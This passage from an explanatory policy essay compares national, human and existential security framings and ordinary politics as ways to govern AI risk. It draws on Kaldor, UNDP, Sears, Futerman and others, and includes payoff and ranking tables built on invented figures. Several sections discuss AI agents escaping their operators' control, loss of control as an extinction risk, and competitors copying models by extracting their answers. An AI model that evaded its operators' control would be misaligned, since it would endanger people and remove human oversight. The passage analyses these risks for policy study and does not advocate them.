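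In the new wars, such as those in Syria or the Democratic Republic of Congo, networks of armed groups live off the violence through looting, smuggling and checkpoints, and the state falls apart. Outside armies that back one side tend to make these wars worse. Kaldor concludes that political institutions must now keep people safe to be effective, and that the old link between a state's legitimacy and its capacity to fight wars no longer holds.

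Kaldor's model is the emergency services. People in a well-run country expect an ambulance, a fire engine or a police officer to come, and she would extend that expectation across borders. Soldiers would behave more like police. The laws of war allow an army to kill some civilians if the military gain is large enough, but she would allow soldiers to kill an enemy only when necessary to save lives.

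Kaldor developed the theory for armed conflict, but it also challenges the assumption behind the AI race, that a state serves its people by being able to defeat its rivals. Pedro Conceição, director of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, made a similar point at the colloquium, calling human security a way to see that many disputes are not zero-sum.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against the idea that wars between states belong to the past. Ukrainians needed an army before they could have much other security. Kaldor has since argued for forces that can defeat an invasion but are poorly suited to launching one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to spend money on repairing software flaws and none on stockpiling them for attacks.

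### What a government would do

The Commission's two methods, protection and empowerment, remain the core of the approach. UNDP has added solidarity, meaning a commitment to work together across borders.

UNDP recommends top-down protections such as human oversight of automated decisions, privacy safeguards built in from the start, and perhaps a global legal instrument on privacy, liability and data safety. A government that took the same approach to advanced AI would test models for the harm they could do to people anywhere, publish the level of risk it will accept, and warn foreign hospitals and grid operators about flaws as promptly as domestic ones.

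UNDP's best example of empowerment from below is Estonia. Its constitution entitles citizens to see the data the state holds on them, and its law requires a log of everything officials do with that data. UNDP reports that these logs helped expose abuses quickly. In its 2025 report, UNDP turns to the economy and calls for work in which people collaborate with AI instead of competing against it, human agency at every stage from design to deployment, and better education and health systems.

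A government would also measure success differently under this framing. The usual measures of a national lead are chips, data centres and the ranking of the best models, whereas UNDP's experimental Index of Perceived Human Insecurity uses survey answers from 74 countries and territories. It gives equal weight to fear of violent conflict, insecurity about livelihood, and insecurity in the neighbourhood. Suppose the data-entry clerk from the earlier example fears a war, but not a civil war or a terrorist attack, and worries about her children's education. She scores 1/3 on conflict, 1/5 on livelihood and 0 on neighbourhood, an average of about 0.18. If AI makes her fear for her job as well, her livelihood score rises to 2/5 and her average to about 0.24.

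The index therefore includes the fears of a car worker in Detroit, which King and Murray's measure hardly counts. But the index has no question about AI or surveillance. A reassuring advertising campaign could also lower the score without making anyone safer. A government would need to count actual harms too, such as wrongful arrests, injuries and attacks on hospitals.

### Using AI to protect people

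Some proposals with similar names are about using AI as a tool for human security rather than protecting people against AI. *AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024) surveys them. The UN refugee agency has used machine learning to predict where people will flee. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation releases resources automatically when a forecast of extreme weather crosses a threshold, and the World Food Programme combines data on weather, conflict and prices to monitor hunger in near real time.

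These uses may save many lives, but a government could fund them all and still leave people exposed to unsafe models or to its own surveillance. Using AI to help people can also conflict with protecting them from its harms. Facial recognition helps displaced children find their families, but a database of refugees' faces also makes them easier to track. Corrigan insists that such tools should support human decisions rather than replace them, and warns that careless use can make a crisis worse.

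### Who would enforce it?

Critics such as Paris complain that human security is a vague concept, but a more practical difficulty is that it doesn't identify anyone with the power to make a state or a company comply. UNDP says that no state can guarantee human security alone, and admits that adding solidarity may not give concrete answers about which institutions the world needs. Some of its examples are discouraging. Autonomous weapons have multiplied despite a campaign to ban them. The World Health Organization set up a pool for sharing Covid-19 technology with the support of Costa Rica and 40 cosponsors, but joining was voluntary for companies, and UNDP judged the results inadequate.

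Supporters of the human security framing reply that states would still enforce it, using the same inspectors under new instructions, because national and local governments have the power to take most of the practical steps. UNDP also cites evidence that appeals to protect others from threats are more effective than appeals to share wealth at persuading people to look beyond their own nation, so voters might support such instructions.

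Another answer is to seek support from security ministries. The Strategist's *Rethinking human security in a new era of threats* (2025), published by an Australian think tank, argues that human security supports national resilience because a country whose people have work, reliable information and trust in institutions is harder for an adversary to manipulate. It therefore recommends that governments monitor digital inclusion, workforce participation and public trust alongside military strength. UNDP has moved in the same direction. Its *Uniting Security and Human Development in an Age of Fracture* (2026) looks for actions that serve both security interests and human development.

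The resilience argument would give human security a budget and officials to carry it out, but it has a serious drawback. The state becomes the referent object again, and individuals matter because they make it stronger. A defence ministry would have good reason to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, but no reason to protect a patient in another country, and it might see a dissident as a threat to cohesion. The argument is a sensible way to win allies for policies that help people at home, but it leaves out the people who most need an alternative to the national security framing.

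The objection about enforcement can therefore be answered when a government means well, but someone else would have to act if the government itself is the danger.

### Does it license intervention?

Kaldor recounts two earlier cases in which strong states acted in the name of threatened people, with mixed results. NATO's war against Yugoslavia in 1999 eventually drove Serbian forces out of Kosovo, which let Albanians return home. But the intervention killed about 500 people, ethnic cleansing accelerated during the bombing, and a small armed group gained power at the expense of a mass non-violent movement. In Libya in 2011, NATO's goal grew from stopping Muammar Gaddafi's attacks on his citizens to removing him. Many civilians died in the fighting that followed, and NATO's local allies were still fighting one another nine years later.

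A powerful state might sabotage a weaker country's AI data centres, or refuse to sell it advanced chips, and claim to be freeing that country's people from surveillance.

UNDP responds by ruling such cases out. Its 2022 framework, like the General Assembly's 2012 resolution, excludes any situation that would fall under the responsibility to protect. Kaldor replies that the bombing campaigns violated the principles of human security, under which force is legitimate only for the direct protection of civilians and within the law. Defenders can add that strong states hardly need human security as an excuse for using force. The deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues already allows for bombing data centres to protect the attacking state.

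These replies show that human security need not lead to intervention, but they make the enforcement problem worse. The more firmly UNDP rules out force, the less it can offer people whose own government uses AI against them. Those people are left with publicity, legal action, asylum and pressure from other governments, which have sometimes worked but often failed.

### Does it neglect rare catastrophes?

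The founders of human security distrusted talk of cataclysm, and their focus on everyday worries persists. The UN Foundation's *People, Power, and AI* (2026), a paper on AI and development, acknowledges that autonomous weapons, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and unknown existential risks could be disastrous for human well-being, but it concentrates on present challenges. A single paper may limit its scope, but if most people who work on human security set these risks aside, defence ministries will be left to deal with the worst dangers.

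The best argument for treating advanced AI as a human security matter is that a catastrophe would also kill individuals. UNDP reports that before the pandemic, armed conflict killed 100 civilians a day and homicide killed another 1,205 people, or about 476,000 deaths a year in total. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, or nearly 17 years of that violence. Someone who cares only about individual lives has ample reason to work on this risk if it is anywhere near that large.

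Speakers at UNDP's colloquium disagreed about whether the danger is real. Ord took it seriously and worried about who imposes it on whom. Rita Singh, a scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the idea that AI itself could destroy humanity. "Humanity is going to destroy humanity if we don't take action," she said, adding that AI was not a tool to fear. According to UNDP, the experts still agreed that human security was a useful approach to managing these risks.

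That agreement is narrower than it appears. If Singh is right, the task is to restrain the people and institutions that would misuse AI, and human security offers a good deal of guidance about them. But if AI systems can act against the intentions of careful owners, someone must also find out how to control the systems themselves. That knowledge will not come from surveys of people's fears or from the rights of affected communities.

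Counting expected deaths still leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent. UNDP's 2022 report comes slightly closer to including them by referring to the equal worth of human beings across generations, but it does not explain how to weigh people who may never be born against people who are hungry now.

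## Two further views: protecting humanity as a whole, and avoiding security language

Nathan Sears designed existential security as a policy to protect humanity as a whole, including the later generations that extinction would prevent. Other scholars would rather not use security language for problems like AI at all, because they think it concentrates power in whoever handles the emergency, whatever the emergency measures are meant to protect.

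### Existential security

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) started from human-made threats that could bring down civilisation or, at worst, end the human species. He found human security and national security poorly suited to such threats, and thought a national framing could even make them worse. A state that feels threatened usually arms itself, and if its weapons can destroy everyone, its own citizens are in more danger too.

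Sears made humankind the referent object of existential security and its survival the core value. The main dangers are human-made, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI, so an asteroid would be a lesser concern. The means are mutual restraint among states, what Sears called comprehensive capabilities, and resilience, which is the ability of societies to withstand a disaster and recover. States and global political institutions carry out the policy and plan several generations ahead.

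Suppose an American company is about to train an AI system that it may be unable to control. A national security official will want to know how far along China is with a similar system. An official who followed Sears would want the same limits on both projects, because losing control of such a system would be as dangerous to humanity in California as in Beijing.

### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

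In his doctoral dissertation, finished shortly before his death in March 2023, Sears asked why states so rarely behave like the second official. He called the problem macrosecuritization failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary measures, but states do too little to remove the danger.

Humanity has no world government to declare an emergency on its behalf, so Sears held that the great powers decide what happens. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, recounts that Sears defined a great power as a state that can destroy humanity and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China qualify. Two accounts of the danger compete within these states. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so all must show restraint. In the other, a rival with the technology threatens the nation, so the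 nation must get it first or get more of it.

Sears named three conditions that affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence each account's domestic supporters have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear the rival more than the common danger.

Sears compared ten cases. Four count as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The failures are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. He examined three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention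 from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that agreement or rivalry among the great powers decided the outcome.

### The Baruch Plan

The clearest example of failure is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and how to inspect states so that none could cheat. That March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Any such plant in national hands would then itself be a warning sign.

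President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the scheme. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes at the head of *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. The world's strongest state was making a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object.

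The negotiations broke down over the order of the steps. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each demand made sense from a national security perspective. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons under the American sequence, whereas the Soviet one would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether Moscow was secretly building a bomb. The Soviet government feared that the American plan would preserve the American monopoly and declined to support it in December.

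The Soviet Union tested its own nuclear bomb in 1949. According to Global Governance Forum (2024), it and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with a combined explosive power of several tonnes of TNT for every person on earth.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, examines why the danger then persisted. In a summary for a general audience, its author argues that Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the threat, states had organised their defences around the weapons and giving them up had become difficult.

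The author's other reason is that most of the risk falls on later generations. If nuclear deterrence has a one per cent chance of failing each year, a president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8 per cent (1 − 0.99⁸), and may reasonably think deterrence worth it if it prevents conventional wars. Over a century, the risk is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), yet each president can make the same calculation until deterrence fails. The author thinks AI companies might reason in the same way about each more capable model.

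### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024, Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory to attack *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay arguing that the United States must win a race to superintelligence. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three refer to an existential race with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the danger that AI poses to humanity.

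Word counts are weak evidence. Aschenbrenner regards the control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem and wants time to work on it, and he can say so without using the word "humanity". Futerman's better evidence is that Aschenbrenner says he worries most about China or another adversary stealing model weights just before an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. Aschenbrenner is less worried about the explosion itself.

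Futerman argued that this way of describing the danger makes it worse, because it rules out a moratorium or a joint international project by treating the necessary partner as an enemy. It also makes a national project hard to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to use its lead for a pause, but Futerman doubted that people who had justified the project as a matter of national survival would ever feel far enough ahead to do so. These precedents strengthen the earlier objection that a government with a lead has time for caution but may not use it.

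Another of Futerman's arguments has held up poorly, because companies have since found enormous sums without a government project. He thought superintelligence might prove so expensive that only a government that saw it as a matter of survival would pay for it, in which case rejecting the national security framing would delay it by years.

Futerman also raised the danger, familiar from the debate about deterrence, that a nuclear-armed rival would attack before superintelligence could defeat its nuclear forces. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could defeat those forces. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could protect them even against superintelligence. Rendall et al. add that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make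 states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

Futerman wrote that the national framing was "definitionally" dangerous, and one reader fairly objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure already includes failing to reduce the danger, so anyone who says that a national framing leads to "failure" is saying that the danger remains, and needs separate evidence that the framing is the reason it remains.

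Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly and called the definition "quite slippery". He answered that the definition establishes only that failure is dangerous, and that the evidence that national framings lead to failure comes from Sears's cases. This repairs the logic, but the argument then depends on ten cases, which are open to other explanations. Intense rivalry could have produced both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, so different language would have changed little. Sears's own first condition, the stability of the distribution of power, could easily have influenced both. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024), another study of nuclear weapons and climate change, also suggests a structural cause. It finds that policy makers in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them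 as lasting conditions.

The list of successes is also open to dispute. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs on it, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The great powers' agreement did not make humanity safer from Soviet biological weapons. Futerman could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization fails and states still act effectively. Great-power agreement and safety often go together, but a theory of AI policy has to explain safety itself.

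### Could a humanity-wide framing succeed?

The reader who objected to the word "definitionally" also finished the essay without understanding why a humanity-wide framing should be feasible for AI. This reader saw so much political opposition to sensible measures that approaching national security officials had come to seem better.

Futerman had several answers. In 1946 one side already had the bomb and would have had to give it up, whereas no state yet has superintelligence or can be sure of winning a race to build it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might threaten human existence, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger as oil companies did. Halting the most advanced AI would also disrupt far fewer lives than rapidly ending fossil fuel use. Finally, scientists have helped bring about agreement before, for example on the ozone layer.

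These points make cooperation conceivable but do not show how to achieve it. AI use has spread widely since Futerman wrote, so a halt would now meet more resistance, especially if it applied to existing models. He also had no good answer for who would persuade a government that already sees AI development as a race. If persuasion failed, he argued, ordinary policies such as technical standards and safety tests would still be better than a national security project.

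He later took a more promising approach. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race undermines the national interest meant to justify it. A state that fell behind might feel entitled to attack, and a skilled adversary might steal the model weights anyway. They describe the two powers' choice as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the difference using invented values for one country, and higher numbers are better.

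| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, because a country that knows its rival will hold back does best to hold back too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals p + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above one half. If winning the race alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 3p + 1, which is always more than 3p, so the country would race whatever it expected of its rival, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If instead the winner would probably lose control of its own system, so that winning was worth only 1, restraint would be better whenever p was above one third.

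Much therefore depends on what leaders think victory would bring. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies the value of 4. They argue for a much lower value, because a race could end in defeat, war or a loss of control that endangers everyone. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so it may be more likely to hold back than Washington assumes.

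Lewis-Jones, who applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons, concludes that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. Here Lewis-Jones concedes a good deal to Aschenbrenner's side of the argument. An appeal to humanity is unlikely to replace the national interest, but evidence about loss of control may change what officials believe the national interest requires. On this reading, Futerman was right that the race is dangerous but too quick to treat the two framings as competitors.

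### Who speaks for humanity?

Even a successful appeal to humanity might leave many people worse off. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome Sears's attempt to define security when the whole species is at risk, but they warn that existential security could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. Someone has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which measures will save it, and governments powerful enough to enforce those decisions can present their own interests as everyone's.

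Hobson and Corry point out that past definitions of humanity excluded people whom colonial powers called "savages" and classed with nature. Speaking of a single endangered humanity also hides that some people create far more of the risk than others and some are far more exposed to it. Their most worrying example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. Hobson and Corry see it leading to worldwide surveillance and to police who act before any crime is committed.

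Sears had similar doubts. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference". His theory adds to the problem, because if agreement among the great powers decides the outcome, a deal between the United States, China and Russia counts as success even though most people's governments would have no part in it.

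The interests of humanity and of individuals can also diverge when everyone is honest. Suppose that a worldwide halt to one line of AI research would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, but delay medicines that would have saved two million people. The halt would prevent 800,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so someone who counts only those people should oppose it. Someone who also counts future generations should probably support it, because extinction would prevent many billions of later lives. Lewis-Jones goes further and writes that existential security dismisses the value of futures in which advanced civilisation has collapsed. Human security would apply to the survivors of a collapse as much as to anyone else.

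Hobson and Corry's warning is a good reason to settle who makes decisions, and how people can appeal them, before anyone receives emergency powers. It is a weaker reason to reject the goal of protecting humanity as a whole. Sears's main instrument is mutual restraint, which would limit the strongest states first, and those states already have wide surveillance powers on national security grounds.

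### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Hobson and Corry also object that Sears treats threats and risks as the same thing. Corry distinguished the two in a 2012 article on climate change. A threat is a direct and looming cause of harm, such as an army at the border. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible later, such as a city built on a flood plain. Governments defend themselves against threats with exceptional measures, but they manage risks with lasting programmes that make a society less vulnerable. Both approaches differ from ordinary politics, in which safety is one aim among many and people bargain over how much weight to give it. Rhinard and colleagues used a similar three-way division in 2024.

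AI agents that might escape their operators' control could fall under any of the three:

| Approach | What officials look for | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-based security | A particular system about to cause harm | An emergency order to shut it down or seize it |
| Risk-based security | Conditions that would let some system cause harm | Permanent testing, monitoring and backup systems |
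| Ordinary politics | Competing interests and values | Liability laws, budgets, public hearings and court cases |

Hobson and Corry think the risk-based approach can spread further than an emergency-based one, even though it sounds milder. An emergency such as an army at the border eventually ends, but the conditions for future harm are everywhere and never quite disappear. An agency that monitors anything that might one day contribute to a dangerous AI system has no obvious point at which to stop.

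### The case for avoiding security language

Ole Wæver, who favoured returning issues to ordinary politics, held that an issue becomes a security issue through "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). A government can therefore accept that a danger is grave and still handle it through ministries, courts and public debate.

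Hobson and Corry explain that Wæver was worried in the 1990s by scholars who wanted to extend security to the environment, poverty and gender equality so that these would receive more attention. He replied that the modern language of security developed alongside the national security institutions of the 1940s, and that it comes with a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". People who borrow the word may also pick up the habit. The warning applies to both human security and existential security, since supporters of both hope to keep the word's urgency and change only what is protected.

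Some evidence comes from cybersecurity, where governments often leave the response to attacks to military and intelligence agencies. Burton and Lain (2020) argue in *Desecuritising cybersecurity* that this has prolonged tensions between governments and companies, and has led officials to classify too much information about threats and to underestimate the wider harm to society. The American process of June 2026, with its secret benchmarks and unpublished directive, has several of the same features.

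The evidence from climate change is harder to interpret. According to E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, describing climate change as a security threat made it a matter of national interest and so hindered joint action. Sears counts it as a failure of macrosecuritization because the great powers never accepted it as an existential threat to humanity. The problem may therefore have been too much security language or too little of the right kind. The ozone case is also ambiguous. Sears lists it as a macrosecuritization success, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals largely through production limits, trade rules and payments to poorer countries, so a supporter of Wæver could credit ordinary regulation.

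Some critics of AI extinction scenarios want to avoid them for a different reason. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend focusing less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. Their complaint about neglected institutions is well founded, but it does not settle how likely a loss of control is. They searched for papers in September 2024 and left out work without peer review, which includes most of what AI companies and independent testers publish about how new models behave.

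### Institutions and resilience

The most developed current programme for handling AI mainly through existing institutions considers advanced AI a transformative technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and set out its outlook. They expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in the technology, to determine how quickly AI alters society. A hospital may have a model that reads scans better than its doctors and still need years to change its routines, insurance and staff training.

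Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should think of AI the way they think of electricity or the internet, not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In 2026 they put more weight on disruption. They and Bommasani now take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and they call for dramatic institutional change.

Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability that nevertheless needs serious reform. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, including but not limited to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. For the electricity grid, resilience would include repaired software, spare transformers and hospitals that can run for a week without mains power.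 Such measures help whether a foreign army, a criminal or an AI agent that nobody meant to cause harm causes the blackout. They also require little secrecy and can be justified without identifying an enemy.

Resilience limits the damage from many failures and gives people time to respond, but it does not give them a way to regain control of an AI system more capable than they are. It is also less useful against a system that keeps looking for new weaknesses, or against an engineered disease that spreads faster than hospitals can prepare.

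### Is ordinary politics too slow?

Parliaments take years to pass laws, and AI may advance too quickly for that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would advance more than ten times as fast as before. They also see the large part that AI agents already play in AI engineering as an early stage of this acceleration. The history of the atomic bomb adds to the concern, because governments that wait until everyone agrees about a danger may find that armies and industries already depend on the technology behind it.

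Kapoor and colleagues can reply that even if technology advances ten times as fast, society will not change ten times as fast. This is persuasive for hospitals and law firms, which must reorganise before they can use AI well, but less so for catastrophic harm. A criminal does not need a hospital to reorganise before using AI to shut it down, and the harm from an AI system that escaped control would not depend on anyone adopting it.

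But emergency politics is not always faster. The European Union declared its access to semiconductors a matter of survival, but Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* finds a mismatch between that urgency and the years it takes to build production capacity. Much of what would make societies safer from AI, such as secure power grids and trained inspectors, also takes years. An emergency decree can release money for this work, but people still need time to learn the skills.

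Ordinary law can also let officials act quickly. Aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft within hours, using powers that legislators granted before any accident and that airlines can challenge in court. A similar law for AI would state in advance what evidence allows an official to halt a model, for how long, and who reviews the decision. Anthropic asked for something similar when it lost the right to offer its models in June 2026.

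Such a law would answer much of the objection if legislators passed it in time and if the first serious accident left people able to learn from it. Grounding aircraft works because a crash leaves the regulator in place. Futerman prefers ordinary politics to a national security project, but thought that ordinary politics could deliver safety tests and company commitments and not an international pause, which would need the kind of exceptional decision that securitization makes possible. People who think only a pause would be enough therefore have much more reason to accept the risks of security language than people who expect a series of smaller, survivable failures.

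## How the framings rank the same AI dangers and whom they let act

People who argue about security language often have different dangers in mind, so the table compares the four views on the same five: theft of model weights, a biological attack planned with AI's help, loss of control, surveillance of people by their own government, and loss of livelihood. Each entry gives what a consistent supporter of that view would probably say, though real governments mix all four. "Ordinary politics" stands for the view that governments should avoid security language. Its entries are the least definite because its supporters would let elections and budgets settle most priorities.

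| Danger | View | Priority | Assumed source of harm | Preferred remedy | Legitimate actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | National security | Highest | A rival state's spies | Guarded data centres, vetted staff, secrecy | Intelligence agencies, cleared companies |
| | Human security | Medium | Anyone who would turn the model on people, including their own government | Secure weights, and warnings to people whom a stolen model could harm | Companies, regulators, affected groups |
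| | Existential security | High if theft speeds up a race | Rivalry between great powers | Shared limits on what anyone trains | Great powers acting together |
| | Ordinary politics | Medium | Careless companies | Security standards, liability | Legislators, courts, insurers |
| AI-assisted biological attack | National security | High | Terrorists, hostile states | Intelligence work, limits on access to models, vaccines for citizens | Security and health ministries |
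| | Human security | High | Attackers, and health systems that leave people unprotected | Clinics, early warning and vaccines in every country | Health workers, international agencies, governments |
| | Existential security | Highest if it could end civilisation | Any group able to make the pathogen | Worldwide limits on dangerous models and materials | Great powers, international inspectors |
| | Ordinary politics | High | Gaps in laboratory and product rules | Licensing, public health budgets | Legislators, health agencies |
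| Loss of control | National security | High, but often below falling behind | A reckless project, above all a rival's | A lead that allows a pause, or sabotage of the rival's project | Governments, armed forces, cleared laboratories |
| | Human security | Disputed | Companies and governments that impose the risk on others | A published limit on risk, and a say for those exposed | Everyone exposed, through governments and civic groups |
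| | Existential security | Highest | The race itself | Mutual restraint with inspections | Great powers |
| | Ordinary politics | Depends on the evidence | Poorly tested products | Testing, and a legal power to halt a model | Regulators, courts |
| Surveillance by one's own government | National security | Low | Foreign spies | Bans on foreign equipment | Security agencies |
| | Human security | Highest | The government and its suppliers | Legal limits, access to one's own data, appeals | Courts, journalists, the people under surveillance |
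| | Existential security | Low, unless it becomes permanent | A regime nobody can remove | Limits on emergency powers | States |
| | Ordinary politics | High | Officials without oversight | Privacy law, elections | Parliaments, courts, voters |
| Loss of livelihood | National security | Low, unless it causes unrest | Foreign competition, disorder | Retraining in strategic industries | Economic and interior ministries |
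| | Human security | High in the broad version, outside the narrow one | Employers' choices, weak safety nets | Income support, a say at work | Workers, unions, governments |
| | Existential security | Low | Disruption that makes cooperation harder | Resilience | States |
| | Ordinary politics | High | Markets and policy choices | Taxes, labour law, bargaining | Parliaments, unions, employers |

Most of the disagreement starts with the source of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula familiar from national security work, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an analyst who looks for an enemy and finds none will rate both the threat and the overall risk near zero, however many people stand to lose their income. The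 Federation reads the formula more broadly, noting that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into a threat, which blurs the line between threat and vulnerability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls its method "risk pathway modeling" rather than "threat modeling" because the second term implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

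The four views agree most about biological attack. Chin traces how a model with dangerous capabilities could lead to the release of a biological agent, and then to mass injury and death. A defence ministry will concentrate on the attacker and the model. A supporter of human security will also want to pay for clinics that can contain the outbreak, including in countries the attacker did not target. Both need developers to stop their models from helping with such an attack.

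Security officials usually worry about lost livelihoods indirectly, because of the unrest that could follow. Chin lists political instability and societal breakdown as possible second-order effects of mass unemployment. A ministry that fears unrest may well pay for retraining, but it will spend the money where it expects riots, which may not be where people are poorest.

Supporters of two views may recommend the same guards at a data centre for different reasons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies began sharing information in April 2026 to detect Chinese competitors who copy a model by extracting its answers. This copying doesn't require the model's weights, so someone who wants to protect a national lead must stop it as well as theft of the weights. Someone who wants to protect individuals will care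 mainly about what the copiers do with their model and whether it has safeguards.

### A numerical example

Suppose a country of 340 million people, in a world of eight billion, has one serious rival. All the other figures in the next table are invented. Loss of control has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A biological attack has a 2 per cent chance of killing 20 million people, spread evenly across the world. Relative power is the country's share of the two rivals' combined military strength. Theft of model weights has a 30 per cent chance of reducing that share by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 6 points.

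| Danger | Expected deaths, world | Expected deaths, own country | Expected loss of relative power | People already harmed, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | 200,000 | 100,000 | 6 points | Almost none |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 400,000 | 17,000 | 0.5 points | Almost none |
| Loss of control | 80 million | 3.4 million | 0 | Almost none |
| Surveillance by one's own government | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 60 million |
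| Loss of livelihood | 300,000 | 10,000 | 1 point | 40 million |

Loss of control ranks first by a wide margin when the government counts deaths, even if it counts only its own citizens. It would stay first among citizens' deaths as long as the chance of extinction exceeded about 1 in 3,400 (100,000 ÷ 340 million), and first among deaths worldwide down to 1 in 20,000 (400,000 ÷ 8 billion). A government can therefore rank this danger first without caring about foreigners or future generations, as long as it believes the chance of extinction is not tiny. People who think the chance is tiny will rank the dangers differently whatever their framing.

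The order changes if the government values relative power for its own sake. Suppose it considers the loss of one point as bad as the deaths of a million citizens. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence already make a similar trade, accepting some risk of losing millions of citizens in order to stay independent. Theft of model weights then scores 6.1 million. Loss of control still scores 3.4 million, because extinction would eliminate the rival too and so cost the country no relative power. Theft ranks first whenever losing a point counts as worse than 550,000 deaths.

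If an agency counts only the hardship it can observe, surveillance ranks first with 60 million people and loss of livelihood second with 40 million, while loss of control falls to last. Human security does not require this way of counting, since King and Murray's measure includes future risks of death. But an agency that sets its budget by surveys and field reports will tend to count this way.

People can also agree on the ranking and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a pause in AI development by this country alone would halve the chance of extinction to 0.5 per cent, preventing 1.7 million expected deaths at home and 40 million worldwide. If the rival carries on and gains two points of relative power, the government that values a point at a million deaths will refuse to pause, because it counts the lost power as equal to 2 million deaths and the pause would prevent only 1.7 million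 at home. If the rival pauses as well and relative power stays the same, the same government will accept. A supporter of existential security would accept in both cases. A supporter of human security would probably accept too, but would ask who loses work or waits longer for medicines during the pause, and what they receive in return.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

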